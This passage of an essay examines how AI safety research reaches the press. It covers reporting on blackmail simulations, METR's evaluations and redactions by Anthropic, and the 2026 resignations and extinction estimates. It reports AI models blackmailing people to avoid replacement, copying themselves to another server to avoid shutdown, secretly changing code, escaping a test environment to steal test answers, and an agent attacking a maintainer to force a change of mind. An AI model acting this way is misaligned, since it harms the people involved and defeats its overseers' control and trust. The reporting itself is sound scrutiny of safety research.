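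A vivid sentence is more likely to get into print, but it may overstate the result. Another author, Aengus Lynch, posted on X in May: "We see blackmail across all frontier models - regardless of what goals they're given." The BBC printed this without interviewing Lynch. The post doesn't mention that the experiment was a simulation or that the models had limited options. A month later, when VentureBeat asked about the current risk to businesses, Lynch answered that permission barriers largely stop today's systems from doing what the models did in the experiment. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first would be much more worried than someone who read only the second.

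Some of the vivid language comes from the research papers. Nolan and Futurism both quoted the researchers' claim that the models had not stumbled into their harmful behaviour. The researchers' wording already suited a news story, so reporters didn't have to exaggerate it.

Researchers may also assume that caveats reduce coverage, but studies of health news suggest that this fear is exaggerated. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* found caveats on only about 15% of the advice and causal claims it checked in press releases. Of the releases that made causal claims, 63% of those with caveats led to news stories, compared with 47% of those without. This may be because better studies attract both careful press officers and reporters, so a randomised trial is more informative. In *Claims of causality in health news*, researchers suggested caveats or clearer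 statements about causes for a random selection of press releases. About 53% of those releases got coverage, compared with 56% of the others, not a significant difference. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* found no significant gain in coverage from exaggeration.

These figures measure whether a story appeared, not whether it included the caveat. A researcher on the phone also has only seconds to choose their words, rather than the days a press officer has to polish a release.

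Katja Grace's mostly good experience with reporters suggests that scientists may also fear unfair coverage more than they need to. But a scientist can be happy with a story that leaves readers with a false impression.

Reporters with enough space include complicated conditions. VentureBeat's article included the 37%, the 6.5%, both authors' reservations and the lack of real cases. For shorter stories, a researcher's best chance of keeping the condition in is to prepare a sentence that makes it part of the finding, like the 19-word version above. An editor who wants to mention the blackmail then has to include the two choices as well.

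### Criticism and follow-up studies

*Lessons from a Chimp*, published in July 2025 by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised the wider research on whether AI models scheme. The researchers compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when scientists relied on impressive anecdotes and read too much into the animals' signs. They called for proper control conditions, clearer theories and less language that attributes beliefs and desires to models. They took the risks seriously but complained that the media often reported the research in "lurid terms".

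The June study answers part of this criticism, because it reported rates over many runs and compared versions with and without the threat. The objection to mental language is harder to dismiss. CBS reported that Batson's team had identified patterns of activity in Claude as "panic", but also told viewers that Claude has no thoughts or feelings.

Summerfield and colleagues also left out context when they summarized a blackmail test in one sentence. They said the scenario was fictional and mentioned the affair, but not that the model was due to be replaced or that its options were limited.

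Famous scientists can spread even shorter versions. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server, and that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) connected the story to an Apollo Research test where researchers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs. Hinton told the magazine that his source was a paragraph in Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4. That report describes such copying as rare and says the example it gives stretches "the limits of plausibility". Whichever source the story came from, Hinton's version left out important conditions. Quanta Magazine later corrected the essay, which had misdescribed how people guided the model in another well-known test.

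In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) attribute the blackmail mostly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the model in the experiment could use tools such as email. They think Claude treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI character might. This supports the worry about "Chekhov's gun", but it also means the contrived test exposed a real weakness.

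They also found that a good score on the test can mislead. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in separate experiments, such training did not reduce misbehaviour on audits that covered different situations. CBS had told viewers that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when Anthropic retested it. Without being told that such training may not improve behaviour in other situations, viewers could easily have concluded that Anthropic had solved the whole problem.

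*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four new kinds of failure in newer models, including secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud. This time the opening summary states that "These are not real-world incidents". The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model and warn that this is too few to rank the models, especially because they were deliberately searching for failures.

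Coverage in 2025 included the caveat that AI models try to coerce people only in simulations. A reporter who repeated that now would be wrong. Lynch and colleagues cite a real incident in which the maintainer of a volunteer software project rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind.

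## METR: why researchers outside the companies are also careful

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit third-party evaluator in Berkeley, California. It studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. Its staff can talk to journalists without asking any frontier lab's press office, so if they still hold back, approval rules and exit contracts cannot be the main reason.

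METR gets its money mainly from donations, has never accepted funding from an AI company, and cannot take gifts from employees of the frontier labs. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But the companies give it free use of their models, and they control access to unreleased models and internal records, which donations can't buy.

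### What access costs an evaluator

Anyone can test a model that is on sale and publish the results, but the companies also use stronger models internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR's staff use their most capable internal model and read its unedited reasoning, and told them how employees used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

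The companies had no right to approve that public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could silently leave the project until it approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined and left this way, readers would not know, and METR's staff presumably couldn't have told a reporter.

METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. That need led to the silent exit and made staff slower to object when a company wanted something removed. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim if they could not solidly defend it and it mattered little to the assessment. They also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on safety, so a reporter who asks METR which company is the most careless is asking for a comparison it has deliberately avoided making.

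METR's dependence on access has not stopped it from criticising a company it works with. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its main claim, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR objected to the sample size and the way the questions were framed, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence. A short news story could easily report only the criticism or only the agreement, making METR sound either alarmed or satisfied.

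Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Such ties might make a researcher reluctant to criticise a company in a newspaper even if no contract forbids it, though the May review shows that they don't rule out criticism in METR's own publications.

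### The November 2026 assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

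METR had by then spent two months on a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes 11 weeks of work with internal performance data, computing and staffing records, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

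Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

Earlier projects had lost much less. In March, METR (2026) listed five redactions connected with its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, and thought that disclosing any of them would have hurt the company somewhat without helping the public much. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review but removed nothing.

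| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February–March | Internal models and non-public information | Some supporting details, not all of them noted in the report |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, March | The report and some confidential material | Five passages |
| Review of a section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Nothing |
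| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November | Extensive internal data and about 15 employees | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October reviewers had the weakest rights but lost nothing, probably because they had seen the least. Evaluators with deeper access learn more of what a company wants to keep secret, so they may understand the company much better without being able to tell a reporter much more about it.

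In November, METR still published its overall conclusions about risk freely. It also had the right to reveal that Anthropic had used its redaction powers, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR could also criticise the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version of the August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the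 public one, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

But a careful reporter would next ask how METR knows, and the best answer is secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from the assessment that METR had a stronger case than it could publish, and notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing parts. An interview is also riskier than a report for someone who has seen this material, because Anthropic checks a report for secrets before it is published, while a secret revealed by accident in an interview can't be taken back.

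### When METR's researchers appear by name

METR's home page lists 23 press items from March 2024 to November 2026. Ten date from 10 to 21 July 2025, just after METR published a study of whether AI tools help experienced programmers. The list may leave out some coverage, but it suggests that reporters pay most attention to METR when it has a surprising result of its own.

That summer, METR reported that the programmers in the study took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, even though they thought the tools had made them faster. Reuters quoted two of the study's authors, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, by name. They said the result had shocked them, and Rush had expected AI to double the programmers' speed. Becker and Rush were the best people to answer Reuters' questions, and no company could redact their data.

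METR had prepared for that attention. METR (2025) describes how staff argued over the title of the main chart, because they expected many people to see nothing else. One option, "Developers Overestimate Speedup", had stronger evidence behind it and seemed likely to hold in more settings. They chose instead to say that AI had slowed the developers down, because they had measured a real slowdown and thought it would be wrong to downplay it. They then put as much context as they could in the title and subtitle. They had learned to do this after an earlier paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete, when many readers took a finding about software tasks that a computer can score as a claim about all work. METR was still correcting misreadings of that paper in January 2026, in a note by Thomas Kwa.

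Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, covered METR's November assessment for the Associated Press on the day it came out. They quote the report several times, include its caveats and mention disagreements within the team, but they attribute all of this to METR and name none of its researchers. The people they name are Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and President Trump. The reporters may not have had time for an interview, or METR may have preferred to rely on the text that Anthropic had already checked.

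METR tends to answer questions about a company's conduct in prepared documents. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony in September 2026 about a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When OpenAI dismissed three people the following month, METR declined to comment. Its staff are experts on what AI agents do and had no obvious way of knowing whether the dismissals were fair, so the refusal doesn't have to mean that METR feared losing access.

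Individual researchers go further on their own blogs. In its review, METR called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, whereas Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, wrote that from her reading of the report it looked as if this had already happened. Cotra (2026) says at the start of *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the views are not her employer's. Kwa attached a longer warning to an estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, saying that others at METR disagreed and that Claude had checked the maths but no second human had. Such notes let researchers speculate without committing METR to their views. A newspaper would probably cut the notes and attribute the claim to a METR researcher.

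METR's staff also have little time for interviews. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* includes a statement from inside METR that describes it as "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development. Its staff struggle to build tests quickly enough, read the companies' safety claims, and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request.

### What speculation can cost

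Safety researchers have particular reason to worry about how other scientists see them. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared that attitude to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has also written that some claims on LessWrong convince established academics that people there are very confident and know very little. An offhand guess about human extinction, printed in a newspaper, would strengthen that impression. METR says that it aims to convince an informed and sceptical audience, and that it generally puts accuracy ahead of influence.

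Researchers who make forecasts also risk being embarrassed by them later. After the November assessment, Mowshowitz recalled that Ryan Greenblatt, who is on METR's technical staff, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's new estimate was about two times. Mowshowitz thought it wise to change one's mind in response to the report, but added that anyone who had to change it a lot had been wrong before. Greenblatt's forecast had been the less dramatic one, so even cautious predictions carry this risk, which researchers can avoid by not giving a number.

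Readers may also assign a researcher to a political camp. People who expect rapid progress can cite METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, while those who think the industry exaggerates can cite its programmer study. METR worried about this before publishing the programmer study, since many of its researchers believe that AI is advancing quickly and that humanity is unprepared. In the Associated Press story, the November estimate appears alongside Amodei's call for a slowdown, Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, and the Trump administration's preference for letting companies police themselves. A METR researcher quoted there could easily have seemed to take a side on all three.

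Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and that it has hired from organisations linked to effective altruism, which funds much of the field. Critics of the companies may therefore consider METR too close to them, and people who find talk of catastrophe overblown may see it as part of the movement that spreads such talk.

### The "Sagan effect"

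The belief that popular scientists are weaker scientists is called the Sagan effect, after the astronomer Carl Sagan. Harvard refused Sagan tenure in the 1960s, and the US National Academy of Sciences rejected him in 1992, when he was probably the most famous astronomer in the world. Many people attributed these rejections to his colleagues' dislike of his popularity.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, surveyed 1,485 researchers for its *Survey of Factors Affecting Science Communication* (2006). One in five agreed that scientists who engage with the public are less well regarded by other scientists.

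Studies of actual careers are more encouraging. In *Scientists Who Engage with Society Perform Better Academically*, Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008) analysed records of several thousand researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Those who did public outreach were more active academically, and outreach had almost no effect on their careers. In *Interactions with the Mass Media*, Peters, Brossard and colleagues (2008) surveyed 1,354 epidemiologists and stem cell researchers in five countries. Of those who had dealt with journalists, 57% were mostly pleased with their latest appearance in the media and 6% were mostly dissatisfied. Far more thought media contact had helped their careers than harmed them.

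Part of the benefit may come from other scientists reading the newspapers. In *Importance of the Lay Press in the Transmission of Medical Knowledge to the Scientific Community* (1991), Phillips, Kanter and colleagues compared medical papers that the New York Times had covered with similar ones it had not. The covered papers received about 73% more citations in their first year. A strike in 1978 allowed the researchers to check whether the newspaper had just picked better papers. For 12 weeks the staff prepared an edition for the record that never went on sale, and the medical papers they covered in it received no extra citations.

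Press mentions were also unrelated to citations in the Reuters Institute's 2019 count of AI academics, so by that measure the academics mentioned most often were not noticeably weaker researchers.

These findings may not apply to a METR researcher who gets a call about Anthropic. Most of the scientists surveyed were probably discussing published work in established fields, and few needed a company's goodwill to carry out their next study. A stem cell researcher who explains a new paper takes a much smaller risk than someone who guesses on the record whether a company will lose control of its models. The surveys may also have missed people who stopped answering reporters after one bad experience.

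There seems to be no comparable survey of AI safety researchers, but individual accounts suggest that they worry more about access and jobs than about scientific reputation. METR has acknowledged in writing that its relationships with companies influenced what it published, and the former OpenAI employee who asked Transformer for anonymity feared retaliation. Safety research has also become more respectable. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and applications to MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. METR employs Cotra and Greenblatt, who have published their judgements and forecasts under their own names.

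## Anthropic, September 2026: a resignation and a colleague's support

METR's researchers publish their personal opinions on blogs that few newspaper readers see. In the summer of 2026, staff at the frontier labs began to state theirs in places reporters were very likely to see, first in an open letter and then on X.

### The July letter

"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

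SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. According to a tally in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, as had 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

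A year earlier, the DeepMind researcher on LessWrong had doubted that even 50 lab employees would sign up to a ban. More than 1,000 signed this letter, but it asked for much less, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Nate Soares accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent hacking, while signatories could take it to mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was right, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

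Many signatories also published their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". But Fortune's report on the letter, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), quoted three people who did not work at frontier labs: the founder of a watchdog group, a policy specialist and the AI professor David Krueger.

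### Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable rather than safer.

"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

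Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied less than 90 minutes later: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

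Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, followed with five numbered points. He wrote that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them. The plan, in so far as there is one, he wrote, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Other colleagues joined in, including Joe Benton, an Anthropic safety researcher, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jason Wolfe at OpenAI wrote that he didn't know how likely extinction was but found the pace "frankly terrifying".

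Coxon spoke to the press as well as posting on X. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an analysis for marketing staff, reports that a Wall Street Journal exclusive ran alongside his post, so he had presumably spoken to the newspaper beforehand. The next day he gave interviews to Axios and CNN, and he also spoke to WIRED. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He made a milder charge to Axios than in his post, saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but was worried about what it might do in future.

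The first post in his thread had 169 million views a week later, when Osterhout (2026) reproduced it in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several. The Associated Press nevertheless reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

### Two former DeepMind researchers

On 14 September Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who had worked on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that AI "has the potential to kill us all". He thought companies could develop it safely, but only if they coordinated to avoid a "manic race". Around the same time Josh Engels, who had been on DeepMind's AGI safety team, warned of "immense harm" within five years. He pointed to reports of models hacking companies, concealing their actions and manipulating people. He took these incidents as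 evidence that today's systems are too poorly aligned to be trusted to build their successors, though he did not consider the incidents especially dangerous in themselves.

Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reported that Chughtai and Engels had just announced their resignations, and Hindustan Times ran a similar headline about Engels, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). But Chughtai had left in July and since joined BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI. Engels had left three weeks earlier for a job at METR, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He was still a working safety researcher, and the news was mostly that he had changed employers.

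Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) quotes Hubinger's phrase in its headline, although the words the article quotes from Chughtai's post are "kill us all". The meaning is nearly the same, but the slip suggests how quickly several people's warnings had merged into a single story.

By then the chief executives had also spoken publicly. On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. President Trump called the warnings a hoax. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such predictions "irresponsible" and said they had no scientific basis.

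### Why a post became news when papers had not

The opinion was not new, and Hubinger's figure would not have surprised anyone in the field. Nolan (2026), reporting the resignation for Fortune in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, more than half put the chance at 10% or higher, according to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. The 2024 question also covered permanent loss of human power, so the answers aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's figure.

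Unlike a survey or a paper, a resignation gives a reporter an event to cover, with a date, a named person and a company the reporter must ask for comment. Coxon had also given up money, and readers can understand "kill us all" without explanation, unlike most findings in alignment research.

But earlier resignations had these advantages too, so a departure, a quarrel with an employer and a plain sentence were evidently not enough to draw as much attention as Coxon's post did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with Jan Leike's in May 2024, which accused OpenAI of neglecting safety and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his post drew about a million views in two days.

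One change since February was in the news. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' computer systems that summer, so readers who doubted that AI could escape its developers' control had recent examples to consider. Public opinion had also shifted. In one poll that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. People angry about electricity bills may have been more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, although the polls can't show that this is why they shared the post.

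Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. Cascades can start by chance and can spread true warnings as easily as false ones. If that happened here, the number of views is weak evidence of whether Coxon was more credible than Sharma.

Hubinger's reply probably made the biggest difference to journalists. A company can suggest that someone who has left is bitter or ill-informed, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer did question how Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". It is much harder to say this of Hubinger, who is in charge of alignment science. When Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the posts two days later, Hubinger's had 40.2 million views, compared with 24.1 million for the part of Coxon's thread he was answering.

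ContentGrip concludes that, for press offices, colleagues who agree with a critic are a bigger problem than the critic. It advises companies not to silence these colleagues, but also to list in advance which well-known employees would publicly side with a critic. An employee who learned of such a list might well hesitate before posting.

### Where the quotes came from

The coverage put several safety researchers in the news, but reporters rarely put questions to them. Besides the Reuters story and Nolan's September article, the table covers four reports: Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), for the Associated Press; The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026); City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*; and AFP's *Ex-Google worker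 adds to AI alarm* (2026). The table lists only people and organisations the reports quote directly.

| Report | Current safety researchers | Former lab researchers | Executives | Academics | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani | None | Coxon (posts) | None | None | Anthropic (earlier statement) |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Hubinger (post) | Coxon (posts) | Altman (television interview), Huang (post) | None | Trump (remarks to reporters) |
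| Nolan | Hubinger, Marks (posts) | Coxon (posts) | None | None | None |
| City AM | Hubinger, Marks (posts) | Coxon (posts) | None | None | Anthropic and the UK Cabinet Office (statements), the politician Darren Jones (remarks and letter) |
| Reuters | None (Hubinger paraphrased) | Coxon, Chughtai (posts) | None | None | Trump (post) |
| AFP | None | Chughtai (post) | Huang (conference remarks) | None | Trump (post) |

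Researchers appear twelve times in the table, five of those times as current safety staff, and all their quotes come from posts. The only interview is with Altman, who had told Bloomberg Television the week before that the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits. City AM writes that Coxon and Hubinger "said" their quotes and doesn't mention X, so its readers could easily assume a reporter had spoken to them.

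The Associated Press tried to reach Coxon, but he did not respond to its messages, even though he talked to several other outlets that week. The first version of the AP story doesn't mention his colleagues; a later one that Fortune (2026) carried adds that two current Anthropic employees agreed with him. NPR had more time and space, and it interviewed researchers for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), a story of about 1,800 words published four days after the resignation.

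None of the six reports quotes an academic, a big change from the older counts of AI news. But six reports are a tiny sample, and broadcasters and politicians still turned to famous professors. Geoffrey Hinton went on the BBC's Newsnight the day after Coxon's post and called 10% a reasonable estimate. Senator Bernie Sanders invited Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark to brief senators, along with METR's Ajeya Cotra.

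Relying on posts also left obvious questions unanswered. In the four reports that give Hubinger's 10%, he doesn't explain how he arrived at it. Only City AM adds that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence that AI systems might help build. He may have said this too late for the earliest stories. Without it, a reader could conclude that current chatbots had a 10% chance of killing them.

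### Blunder, marketing or warning

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Others believed he meant it and were appalled. The writer Cal Newport found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation, and in the headline of his response he accused Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people.

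The marketing theory holds that extinction warnings help sell AI, because a product dangerous enough to end humanity must also be powerful enough to be worth buying. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings can advertise the technology's power. In another version of the theory, the big companies want rules that only they can afford to follow.

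Alexander rejects all such theories. He argues that experts with no company ties are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would be an incredibly stupid corporate plot. His first two points are good evidence that the fear is sincere, but they don't refute Serazio's weaker claim, because a sincere warning can still help sell a product.

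Coxon lost equity, so it is hard to accuse him of trying to raise Anthropic's value, but his loss isn't evidence of the motives of those who stayed. Drake Thomas, one of them, promised that he and his colleagues were simply scared and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing". Hubinger's post is perhaps better evidence, because it included something a company would be unlikely to advertise. He said that his employer had no plan to solve alignment for the technology it was trying to build.

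Anthropic's prospectus also presented the subject as a business risk. It listed "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that it also warned that the company's views on safety could provoke politicians and regulators. Companies have to disclose risks to investors, so these warnings prove little about Anthropic's sincerity. The shares began trading on 19 November. According to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion and the price closed 17% higher on the first day. This doesn't show whether the warnings attracted investors or merely failed to put them off.

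Fortune (2026) published the more practical criticism that Coxon gave ordinary readers nothing to do. He addressed his main appeal to other researchers, urging them to "call for different conditions".

### What "more than 10%" means to an outsider

Gold (2026) objects to the number itself in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Most people, including journalists, will assume that a percentage from Anthropic's alignment science lead is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, for example, attributes the figure to an "Anthropic safety researcher" and omits Hubinger's words "I personally think".

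Hubinger's figure is a personal probability, meaning how strongly he believes something. Such probabilities can be tested over many forecasts. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten. Nobody can check a single forecast of extinction this way. Suppose one researcher says 10%, another says 1%, and humanity survives the decade. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so survival was only 1.1 times as likely on the second view and would hardly help to decide between them.

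Leaving out the number is also a problem, because readers can't tell whether "AI could kill all humans" means a chance of one in a million or one in two. Chughtai's quoted warning has no figure and Engels called the chance hard to quantify, but the headlines about them were just as frightening.

Axios explains that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with risks they know. Axios gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. An outsider who reacts with alarm is treating the figure as too precise, but has understood quite well Hubinger's main point that the danger is serious and nobody yet knows how to prevent it.

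### Anthropic's response and its rules for staff

Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press or The Philadelphia Inquirer. A spokesperson later told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". The spokesperson also supported a lawful, verifiable way for companies to jointly pace the release of powerful models. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson did not dispute Hubinger's figure or his remark that there was no plan.

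None of these reports mentions any disciplinary action against the employees who agreed with Coxon. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes frontier labs' policies on posting to X as "largely freewheeling", but it covers several companies and doesn't quote a written rule from Anthropic. Coxon was probably also free to criticise the company, because Anthropic had begun removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements two years earlier. The two DeepMind researchers in the news that month spoke after they had left.

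Marks and another Anthropic employee, Anna Wang, said they were writing in a personal capacity. Zeteo mocked Wang for this, since she had named both her current and former employers in the same post. Hubinger's post had no disclaimer and used "we". The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* then summarised his message as a warning that "his company believes" AI could kill all humans. A press office would probably have caught the "we", but it would probably also have stopped the post.

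### Do researchers now rival chief executives?

On 2 October Curi concluded that some researchers had become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in shaping the debate on AI safety and regulation. Her best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and employees say they helped push it towards supporting regulation. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI's positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources say executives were also responding to political pressure and trying to influence rules they could no longer avoid.

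The researchers have power because they are scarce. The most sought-after have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that angers them may lose them to a rival. This power belongs mainly to people who can make models more capable, and Curi doesn't say how many of her "elite" researchers work on safety. A safety researcher whom few competitors want to hire has much less bargaining power.

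Researchers can also have influence inside a company without being quoted in the press. Curi's article quotes an OpenAI spokesperson and an unnamed source close to the Trump administration, but it doesn't quote any researcher by name.

It is also unclear whether the researchers led and the executives followed. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's post, but he had already signed the July letter, and Altman and Pachocki had given warnings only days before the resignation. Nolan cited a blog post by Pachocki for the hope that AI systems will learn to make their successors safe, although Marks had just set out much the same plan in the thread she was quoting.

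## OpenAI, October 2026: three dismissals and the use of unnamed sources

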